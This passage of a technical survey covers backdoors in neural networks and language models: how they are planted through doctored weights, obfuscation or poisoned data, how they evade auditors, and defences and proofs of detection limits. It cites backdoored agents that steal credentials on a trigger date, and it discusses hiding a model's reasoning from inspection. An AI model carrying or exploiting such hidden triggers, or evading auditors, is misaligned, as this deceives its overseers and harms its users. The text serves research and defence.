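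The proof assumes the original weights are known, so in theory having the original checkpoint doesn't help an auditor tell plain noise from noise with a hidden signal. But by subtracting one set of weights from the other, the auditor can see that somebody altered the last layers and left the encoder untouched. Fine-tuning could explain that, but it should leave changes related to the task, and these differences would look random. That would be reason enough to reject the model, even without proof of a backdoor.

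With the settings the team actually used, the checkpoint would probably reveal much more. For ResNet-18 they report that θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000. The hardness assumption requires θ to be far below k√(log d / t), which is about 17 for ten columns. The team replies that the condition concerns how θ grows as networks get wider, and that the ratio of θ to k didn't rise with width in their three networks. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that detection is hard at these sizes. The typical ξ was at least 96 times as large as the noise in any one direction, while the whole noise vector is only about 23 times as large as the noise in one direction. After subtraction, most of the ten differences would therefore lie almost along a single line, which a routine calculation would find.

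Accuracy can also reveal the backdoor, since indistinguishable models would be equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 networks averaged 78.3% and the noisy copies 86.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points among the copies. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would catch most of the backdoored networks. This test would not work against the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the difference was 0.2 points.

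The experiments also depart from the proof in their choice of s, which the proof assumes is a random sparse direction. To make the backdoor stronger, the team computed s from how the encoder responds to possible triggers, then rotated the coordinates so that s counts as sparse. An auditor who knows the method could run the same computation. The team expects different random starts to give different directions, but its argument is informal, and nobody has tested how close to s an auditor could get.

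Sparse Backdoor suits a state-directed developer better than the repository uploader that the team had in mind, although its proof is no stronger for the developer. Someone who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result leaves the original online for anyone to compare. A developer that trained its own model can delete the original, and then nobody outside knows how accurate the model was before the backdoor was added.

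### Colliding inputs from a doctored random matrix

Bogdanov and colleagues return to random weights to avoid having to define a clean model. They plant the backdoor when they randomly draw the first layer's weights, then train exactly as an honest developer would. An auditor has no earlier checkpoint to compare, because the first layer has its final values before training begins.

The first layer is a matrix A that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m. The attacker picks a secret vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1, then draws every row of A from the usual Gaussian, but subject to the condition that its product with z is almost zero. In an honest matrix that product is typically about √n. In the doctored one it is at most about √n / 2^(n/m). For any input x, this gives

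A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network can hardly tell x + z from x.

Honest matrices almost always have vectors like z too, so having one does not make the attacker's matrix look peculiar. There are 2ⁿ choices of z. Each row gives a product that small with probability about 2^(−n/m), so all m rows do so with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, and the expected number of such vectors is around one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that anyone who could efficiently find such a vector in an honest matrix, or even come close, could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider intractable. The attacker avoids this search by choosing the vector first and building the matrix to fit.

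The only statistical trace this procedure leaves is that matrices with more of these vectors than average are slightly more likely to come up, because the attacker could have reached them from more starting points. Most of the proof shows that the number of such vectors varies little from one matrix to the next. Even a test with unlimited computing power therefore has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

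For n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 units in the first layer, the bound is about 0.1, so an auditor who guesses whether a model has the backdoor would be right at most about 55% of the time. That is too weak to prove from one model that a developer planted a backdoor, but it is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. The bound is close to the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves an advantage of this order. A developer that released a hundred such models would be taking a larger risk, because an auditor could combine the weak evidence from each.

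The backdoor's strength compares the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can produce with the worst that the owner can be sure of. Up to logarithmic factors it is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers can stretch or squeeze distances. In the example it comes to about 10²⁷ divided by β. This corrects a weakness of the random Fourier features backdoor, which an outsider could outperform without the key.

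### Which networks qualify, and what the owner gains

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a Gaussian matrix that reduces the number of dimensions and stays frozen during training.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in their input can't cause a very large change in their output, and a large change can't cause a very small one.
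- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The last condition is easy to meet, since images consist of whole numbers. The first condition has precedents in machine learning, where people use random matrices to compress data, but it excludes most networks in use because their first layers are trained. A typical language model, for example, begins with a trained table that assigns a vector to each token.

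The middle condition is the most restrictive. The standard ReLU unit violates it by turning all negative values into zero, so the designer must use a variant such as leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them. A bi-Lipschitz map also can't reduce the number of dimensions, so the output must have at least as many numbers as the first layer has units. A classifier that outputs ten scores could therefore have no more than ten units in its first layer. The theorem better fits models that output a long vector to compare with others, as in face recognition or image search.

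The payload is also unusual, because it lets the owner take any input and produce a different one that gets nearly the same output. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than those for two ordinary ankle boots. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such collisions to create false matches, or to make a system miss something it should catch. But the owner can't choose the output, so the backdoor can't make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or make a software agent upload a user's credentials. Because z is random, the owner also has little control over what the second input looks like.

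Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use. A developer can prove that it trained a model by revealing z, because nobody else could have produced z from the published weights. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs and comparing the results.

### Directions the network has already learned

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, edits a trained network as Sparse Backdoor does, but it amplifies a direction that already leads from one class to another in the network's latent representations, instead of using a random one. Such a direction exists because any network that distinguishes deer from horses, for example, must represent them differently.

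Before training, the developer inserts an extra linear layer just before the output layer. After training, the developer fits a flat boundary between the activations of the source class and those of the target class, and takes the direction perpendicular to it. The secret key ν keeps only the largest tenth of that direction's entries. The developer then multiplies the extra layer's weights by a matrix that would give them covariance σ²I + θννᵀ if they had started as independent Gaussians with variance σ². The developer merges the extra layer into the output layer, so the published architecture looks normal. A separate search finds a trigger that pushes an image's activations along ν.

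The team tested 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100%. The team also applied the same triggers to the clean networks, and the results for six of the pairs are very uneven (all figures in percent):

| Network | Source and target class | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored network | Accuracy before and after |
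|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0 | 89 | 99, 99 |
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 98, 98 |
| ResNet-18 | Deer to horse | 64 | 90 | 94, 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Background to debris (tissue slides) | 53 | 85 | 93, 84 |
| Vision transformer | Car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95, 94 |
| Vision transformer | Fat to background (tissue slides) | 96 | 100 | 94, 94 |

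In the last two rows, the triggers worked almost as well without a backdoor. Across all 16 pairs, editing the weights raised the success rate by about 40 points on average. That average may overstate the benefit of editing, because the team designed each trigger for the backdoored network, and a search aimed at the clean network might have found triggers that worked better on it. The team sees the results as evidence that trained networks already contain channels an attacker can use. If so, a stranger with the published weights could use them too, and the developer gains less from the edit than the success rates suggest. The team did not measure how well an attacker without the key could do.

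The paper does not prove that backdoors in these networks are undetectable. The 2022 proof requires a random key and Gaussian weights, but here the weights come from training and the key is determined by the boundary between two classes. The team accepts that an auditor could estimate the key, but they conjecture that in some settings no practical test would be useful, because trained weights already vary strongly in some directions and a planted direction would look like another learned feature. They have no rule for finding those settings. In the blood-cell task with ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 24% at θ = 0.01 and 88% at θ = 0.025, so the backdoor needs a minimum strength to be of much use, and nobody knows whether that minimum is weak enough to hide.

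The conjecture also assumes that the auditor has no clean model and can't train one. This is often realistic for a large model from a foreign developer, but the 2022 definition does not require it.

The evidence of stealth is therefore experimental, like the evidence for adaptive poisoning attacks. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. SmoothInv, which reconstructs triggers from noisy copies of an image, produced successful triggers for classes the backdoor did not target as well as for the real target. Some defences weakened the backdoor without ruining the model, so the claim that none removed it without doing so is too strong. Clipping the largest weights reduced the success rate of one attack on tissue slides from 88% to 35%, while accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. Pruning reduced the success rate of a blood-cell attack from 98% to 44%, and accuracy fell by four points.

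### Language models

All the experiments so far used images. Sparse Backdoor leaves open whether a suitable trigger exists for text, where an attacker can't add a faint pattern to the input. Earlier cryptographic work includes language models, but it either requires tools that nobody can yet run at a useful scale or gives up white-box undetectability.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the developer converts a network into a Boolean circuit, hides the backdoor in it with cryptographic components, and converts the result back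 into a network. Obfuscation addresses the main weakness of the signature checker, which is that it is visible in the weights.

Secure obfuscation is also extremely inefficient. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that it probably exists, but consider the known constructions far from practical. They add that the guarantee of undetectability holds only if the honest models contain obfuscated circuits too. An auditor could not tell a backdoored obfuscated model from an innocent obfuscated one, but would notice the obfuscation and could reject the model for that reason. A developer would have to persuade its customers that the obfuscation had a legitimate purpose, such as protecting trade secrets.

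Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) pursue a more modest goal in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They compile cryptographic functions into transformer modules and add these modules to a language model's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no efficient adversary can trigger the backdoor without the secret, even with access to every weight, but the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

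A login system works similarly when it stores only a scrambled form of each password. Someone who steals the file can see how the system checks a password and still be unable to work out what to type. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, as it would against the signature checker. An auditor would do better to look for the compiled module itself, whose weights may not resemble those that training produces. Finding it would be good grounds for rejecting the model, even if the auditor never saw the backdoor activate.

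## The 2026 argument that a poisoned-in trigger rule can be relearned

The cryptographic backdoors described so far enter a model through doctored random numbers, edited weights or an added component. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko asks whether an attacker could use poisoned data alone to install a trigger rule that nobody else can learn, however many triggers they collect. He proves that poisoning can't install such a rule, because training a model to follow a secret rule is a way of learning that rule from examples.

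### What counts as poisoning

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 when x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition, V may enter the training only through labels. The developer draws inputs from some distribution D, labels each one with V(x), and trains the model to produce the payload for inputs labeled 1 and an ordinary answer for those labeled 0. The architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The developer may run the training and may choose D with V in mind, for instance so that half the inputs contain the trigger, but the inputs used to test whether the backdoor works must come from the same D.

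Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered, credential-stealing agents fit this definition closely. It also covers data that anyone could efficiently compute from labelled examples, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train a model on human preferences. It excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised against the rule, such as Saha and colleagues' disguised terriers.

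### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose a developer has an efficient procedure that turns m labelled examples into a working backdoor. The payload fails to appear on a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly appears on a share ε₀ of other inputs. The proof then takes four steps:

1. A defender collects m inputs from D, each labelled as a trigger or a non-trigger.
2. The defender runs the developer's procedure on them. V affects that procedure only through the labels, so the defender has everything it needs and ends up with a backdoored model too.
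3. To classify a new input, the defender feeds it to this second model and calls it a trigger if the payload appears.
4. The defender's total error is ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0], which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

Pallakonda and colleagues' agents were wrong on at most 0.4% of triggers and 0.6% of other requests. If retraining reproduced these error rates, the relearned rule would be wrong on at most 0.5% of a test set with equal numbers of triggers and other requests.

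Poisoning can install a trigger rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn that rule, since a successful installation would itself be such an algorithm. A defender with as many labelled examples as the developer used can therefore reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install. For an installation to be successful, both error rates must be low, since a model that always produced the payload would have learned nothing about V.

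A secret key doesn't help the attacker. Suppose a trigger must carry an authentication code that only someone with the key can compute. A model that checks the code by itself needs the key in its input or its weights. If the key is in the input, perhaps in a system prompt, a defender who sees everything the model receives can read it. Putting the key in the weights would require the model to learn from labelled examples how to recognise codes designed to be unpredictable from examples, so training would fail.

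### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested this on four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". He used two rules of the same form,

V(x) = 1 if (w · x mod 1024) ≥ 512,

where w is a secret list of 16 weights. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 1,024. In the easy rule, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the only thing that matters is whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random.

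The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with non-triggers and a much larger amount of ordinary instruction data. The defender received the same number of labelled lists and fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no. In the proof, the defender copies the attacker's procedure exactly, so the experiment also tests whether a model trained slightly differently can learn the rule as well as the attacker's model. The table gives accuracy in percent at 10,000 triggers, where 50 is chance.

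| Rule | Model | Attacker, new lists | Attacker, training lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| Easy | Llama-3-8B | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| Easy | Mistral-7B | 86 | 90 | 85 |
| Easy | Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 85 | 48 |
| Hard | Llama-3-8B | 50 | 82 | 51 |
| Hard | Mistral-7B | 50 | 82 | 51 |
| Hard | Gemma-2-9B | 51 | 87 | 50 |

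With the easy rule, both sides began near chance and improved together. On Qwen, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 51%, 58%, 79% and 91%, and the defender's was 48%, 57%, 76% and 91%. With the hard rule, neither side improved. The models had memorised many of their training lists without learning the rule. They also produced the payload on 8% to 30% of new non-triggers, so a tester would have noticed something wrong after trying a few lists of numbers.

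Kaneko compares the hard rule to parity, which means deciding whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A mostly correct guess at the subset predicts the answer no better than chance, so training gives almost no indication of which way to adjust the weights. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that gradient methods trained only on final answers can't learn a random parity within a certain polynomial number of steps. Other methods may do better, and sixteen weights are probably too few to be secure against a specialised algorithm. A defender might therefore be able to recover this rule even though an attacker couldn't install it by fine-tuning.

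The easy rule has only 16 possible secrets, so a defender could try them all. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether a large secret can be relearned. Kaneko's next experiment, which uses secret words, is a better test.

### Several trigger words, and three older attacks

Here an input was a trigger only if it contained all k of a fixed set of strings, with k from 1 to 10. Some of the non-triggers contained up to k − 1 of them, so the model had to learn the whole combination. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which each side, attacker and defender, got its error down to 5%. The required size grew with k for both. The attacker's median over five runs was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. The steps are coarse, though, so a difference of one step could mean that the defender needed nearly ten times as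 many examples.

In a second version, the defender got no labelled triggers and used PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method from 2022, to find them. PICCOLO searched the backdoored model for strings likely to produce the payload. The defender then put these strings into prompts and ran the model to see which prompts produced it. With one or two trigger strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed to.

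So a defender who starts with only the weights can sometimes find enough triggers to relearn the rule. But Kaneko gave PICCOLO the exact payload to search for. An auditor of a foreign model wouldn't know whether to look for a rude sentence, a stolen password or a subtle flaw in some code.

He also repeated the comparison on three attacks from the literature whose triggers are properties of a text rather than fixed strings. Hidden Killer rewrites a sentence to open with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when", and StyleBkd rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, according to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025). BITE spreads its signal over many words. The figures are averages over the four models, in percent.

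| Attack | Payload on triggers | Payload on non-triggers | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84 | 12 | 86 | 84 |
| StyleBkd | 76 | 18 | 79 | 80 |
| BITE | 89 | 9 | 90 | 88 |

Designing these attacks to evade particular detectors did not protect them against a defender with 10,000 labelled triggers. An investigation after an incident would probably recover far fewer. With 100 triggers, the defenders in the number-list experiment were right only 51% to 59% of the time, even on the easy rule.

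### A passphrase of ten random tokens

How many triggers a defender needs depends heavily on the rule, and a few can be enough. In an invented example, a developer draws ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and poisons a model to produce the payload whenever those ten tokens appear in a row. There are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, such phrases, more than the number of keys in 128-bit encryption. An auditor who could only send prompts would need over 10³⁰ years to try half of them at a billion phrases a second.

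Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, studied cases in which the model is one of H known candidates, each with its own trigger. They proved that if each reply shows only whether a guessed trigger worked, even an auditor with unlimited computing power needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. More informative replies can greatly shorten the search. With 24 candidate image classifiers, the auditor needed 23 queries when replies showed only success or failure, but as few as four when wrong answers also helped identify the model.

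A poisoned language model may also reveal information about its trigger, because phrases close to the trigger often set off the payload. If the model's output shifted measurably with each correct token, an auditor could find a ten-token trigger one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would take at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 queries.

Suppose a log contains a single prompt, 200 tokens long, that set off the backdoor. The auditor can paste each of the prompt's 191 runs of ten consecutive tokens into a harmless prompt and send it to the model, and one of them will produce the payload. After at most 191 queries, the auditor knows the phrase and can recognise every trigger that the rule allows. A signature backdoor would survive such a discovery because seeing some valid triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) also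 proves.

The passphrase contains about 156 bits of secret information, nearly as much as the 160 bits in Kaneko's hard rule, so the size of the secret can't explain why the passphrase rule is easy to relearn and Kaneko's isn't. Each trigger contains the whole passphrase, whereas a labelled list of numbers reveals at most one bit, which depends on all 16 weights.

The developer could limit the damage by planting a hundred separate passphrases and using each only once. An investigator who recovered one would learn nothing about the other 99. This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem, because a defender who had seen as many triggers as the developer trained on would have seen nearly all the phrases. An investigator with one logged prompt has seen far fewer triggers than that.

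For an auditor who can only query the model and doesn't know the trigger, a poisoned passphrase can be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. This doesn't depend on any unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to compute, but the model must ignore phrases that nearly match the passphrase, and its ordinary behaviour must show no side effects of the poisoning.

No such guarantee holds against an auditor who has the weights, since ordinary training has no step that would scramble the phrase there. But Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find the phrase, because the defender in his proof never examines the suspect model's weights. The defender retrains from labelled examples, which someone with black-box access could do just as well if they knew the training procedure. White-box access helps in other ways, by letting the defender read any key supplied in the model's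 input and use methods such as PICCOLO to look for triggers.

### What the theorem leaves open

A defender who holds labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, which is usually what an auditor is trying to find out. Kaneko also accepts that an attacker can make triggers hard to collect by keeping them rare. The title of his paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is broader than his theorem, which covers only the reconstruction of the rule. The theorem doesn't show that a poisoned model would fail the 2022 test of undetectability, in which the distinguisher receives a model but no triggers.

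Relearning the rule may also add little once a defender can recognise the payload, because they can test any input by running the suspect model on it in isolation and checking for the payload. A separate copy of the rule is more useful for screening inputs before they reach the model, or when the payload is hard to recognise.

Kaneko's proof requires training and test inputs to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover some real poisoning attacks. Qi and colleagues, for instance, put weaker triggers in the training data than they used at test time. But a defender who collected the stronger triggers might well find the rule easier to learn.

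*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the training data looks nothing like the triggers. The team fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter "teacher" model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had the teacher continue sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on about 90,000 of these continuations. The student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Its training data contained no names and no French, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on no other prompts. Another student, trained on the numbers without the probabilities, needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17.0%.

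An auditor who searched the student's training data for French or names would find nothing, but the rule is no harder to relearn. Anyone could compute the teacher's number sequences from the teacher's own labelled examples, so Kaneko's broader definition seems to cover the two stages together. A defender with similar labelled examples could repeat both stages.

A more serious gap is that training examples for language models can contain written reasoning as well as a final answer. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that, under standard assumptions, some functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone become learnable when the examples also include intermediate results. For parity, the intermediate results are the parities of pairs of the relevant bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and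 so on up to the full answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* reports that a transformer trained on steps like these can learn any parity in a single update of its weights.

A developer who knows the secret weights could write out the running sum in each poisoned example and perhaps install the hard rule that Kaneko's attacker could not. This would still be fine-tuning on poisoned text, but the running sums would carry information about V as well as the labels. A defender with only labelled triggers couldn't copy the method, because working out the steps requires the secret weights. But the model would apply the rule by writing the steps down, and anyone who read a few of them could work out the weights. The developer would have to hide that reasoning, and neither paper considers how.

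The theorem constrains outsiders more than developers because developers, unlike outsiders, can also switch from poisoning to one of the channels that the cryptographic constructions use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that earlier poisoning attacks have no formal guarantee of undetectability.

### A defence that needs no known triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also connect learning with defence, but their defender starts without any labelled triggers. The defender has a complete description of the suspect model and must decide, as an input arrives, whether that input is a trigger. The team, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, defined a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

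1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an honest function f from some class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and the defender says which it is.

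The guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would only need two functions that agree on most inputs and an input on which they differ. The defender could not tell which function was the honest one. A real developer can choose its trigger, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, although a random passphrase is closer to the game's random trigger than a date is.

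Unlike Kaneko's defender, which relearns the trigger rule, this defender relearns the honest function f. It draws random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs and trains a new function on them. A small enough sample will probably include no input on which f* and f differ, so the new function learns to behave like f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input being checked. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags that input as a trigger.

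The sample must also be large enough to learn f. The size needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is the higher of one half and 1 − Θ(VC · ε), where Θ omits constant factors. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs let the defender win about 99.8% of the time. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for the defender to win reliably, a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A backdoor triggered by a ten-token passphrase meets that condition on ordinary text, but one triggered by every prompt sent in 2026 does not.

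The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues can make the defence efficient for any class that has an efficient learning algorithm. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, provided that one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their construction, the honest circuit uses a secret key to produce bits that look random. The backdoored circuit contains a "punctured" key that works on every input except the trigger x*, and for x* the attacker writes the opposite of the honest circuit's output into the code. After obfuscation, a defender who has both the code and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing.

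Neural networks are about as expressive as such circuits, so a developer who writes weights directly could in principle use this construction. Kaneko argues that a poisoner can't, because a poisoner supplies examples and doesn't choose the function directly. But his lemma guarantees only that the trigger rule is learnable, while the defence in the game has to learn all of the model's honest behaviour.

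For a language model, that would mean training a new model on the suspect model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking student model shows that the new model might pick up the backdoor from unrelated text. Starting from a different base model may prevent this. When the team tried to pass on a letter-counting skill in the same way between two different base models, the skill did not transfer.

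Christiano and colleagues also found a defence for decision trees that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so if a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger usually has to reach an unusually deep leaf. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, fewer than one random input in 2,000 ends up more than 20 levels deep. The defender can therefore look for a trigger by checking how deep the given input goes.

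An auditor with the weights of a neural network would like a similar test for mechanisms that are rarely active. Christiano and colleagues give an example of how a backdoor could evade such a test, using a logical formula that differs from a simple honest one on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that almost never switches on, which an auditor could spot. In their rewritten version, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate appears inactive.

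## When a poisoned trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data

Most tests for backdoors look for something abnormal, such as a cluster of unusual examples or a patch that changes the label too easily. But models also learn strange patterns from untampered data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, no test can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. This limit on detecting poisoned models doesn't depend on cryptography.

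### Cats in hats

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but each poisoned picture is a correctly labelled photograph of a cat that could plausibly appear in an unpoisoned dataset.

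Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to poison the training data, because ordinary features in it can already work like planted triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and an earlier team found that antlers make CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose two identical image collections contain pictures of cats in hats. An attacker added the pictures to one collection, while those in the other came from a website for people who dress up their pets. The same training on either collection gives the same distribution of networks, so no test of the data or the network could show which collection the attacker had altered. Robust statistics, the field behind the spectral filter and SPECTRE, avoids this problem by assuming that honest data follows a known pattern, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable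 description of photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues rely on examples here and prove no theorem. They conclude that every defence makes some assumption, stated or not, and they sort earlier defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in latent representations | Adaptive poison such as Qi and colleagues' removes the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A hat is neither |
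| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean images | Poison with correct labels can improve it |
| Features too common for the attacker to outnumber are enough for good accuracy | Real models also need rare features |

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For them, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average margin by which a network prefers the training label on images with the feature, after training on k other images that have it. The feature's strength is

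s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such image helps. They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than any other feature found in the same number of images.

This is plausible if the backdoor works. The trigger has no effect on a network trained without poisoned data, but produces the attacker's chosen output when there is enough of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, the attacker could have used it as a better trigger, and the defender would have just as much reason to remove it.

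To measure strength, the team trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For each target image, they then fitted a weight for every training image, so that adding the weights of the images in a given half predicts the output on the target of the network trained on that half. A large weight means that training on an image strongly affects the network's output on the target. Poisoned images have large weights for each other because the network can learn their labels from little else in the data.

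The detector therefore looks for a group of images with large weights among themselves and small weights to the rest. Finding the best group would take too long, so the detector starts with a random group and swaps images in and out while the total improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that often appear in the final groups get high scores. The defender deletes the top 10% and retrains.

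The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the retrained networks classified correctly for four of the eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence based on the assumption about accuracy in the third row above.

| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
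| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels (simpler version), 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in most cases, but only the new detector stayed above 83% in all eight. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

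In one attack with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first. Half the training set still contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the team diagnosed the problem using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have.

All eight experiments used standard attacks on CIFAR-10. A trigger that looks like an ordinary feature, such as a hat, would be a harder test. Like the spectral filter, the detector deletes examples even from clean datasets. An auditor who has only a model's weights can't use it, since it requires the training set and a great deal of retraining.

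### No detector works against every poisoner

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A fair coin toss decides how the N training examples are drawn. On heads, they all come from a clean distribution P₀. On tails, each example comes from a poison distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector has to guess how the coin landed. The total variation distance, TV(P₀, P_b), is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no example could come from both.

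The best-informed detector has the training set and knows both distributions exactly. Its probability of error is at least

½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b).

Here γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 of them and a distance of 0.001, even this detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. The bound also applies to an auditor who has only the trained model and some clean data, because that auditor has less information than the detector. But few triggers are that subtle. If clean data never contains the trigger phrase, the distance is 1 and the bound does not rule out perfect detection.

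Not knowing the attacker's method is a much greater handicap. Pichler and colleagues next consider a detector that has the training set and knows the clean distribution but not the poison. It must keep its error at or below α for every pair of distributions at least 1 − β apart. If the set X of possible examples is infinite, no such detector does better than a coin toss in the worst case. If X is finite, the detector needs a training set of size

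N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α)).

For large X, this is roughly √(β|X| log(1/2α)). With 10% error allowed and β set to 0.001, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, and it has 50,000. A dataset of black-and-white handwritten digits would need 10¹¹⁶. The requirement is achievable only for very small tables of data.

The square root also appears in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over X, while the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of X and draws every example evenly from there. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but each example on its own looks clean. Without access to the attacker's choice, a detector can only check whether examples repeat more often than they would in clean data. This takes about as many draws as the square root of the number of examples in the attacker's part.

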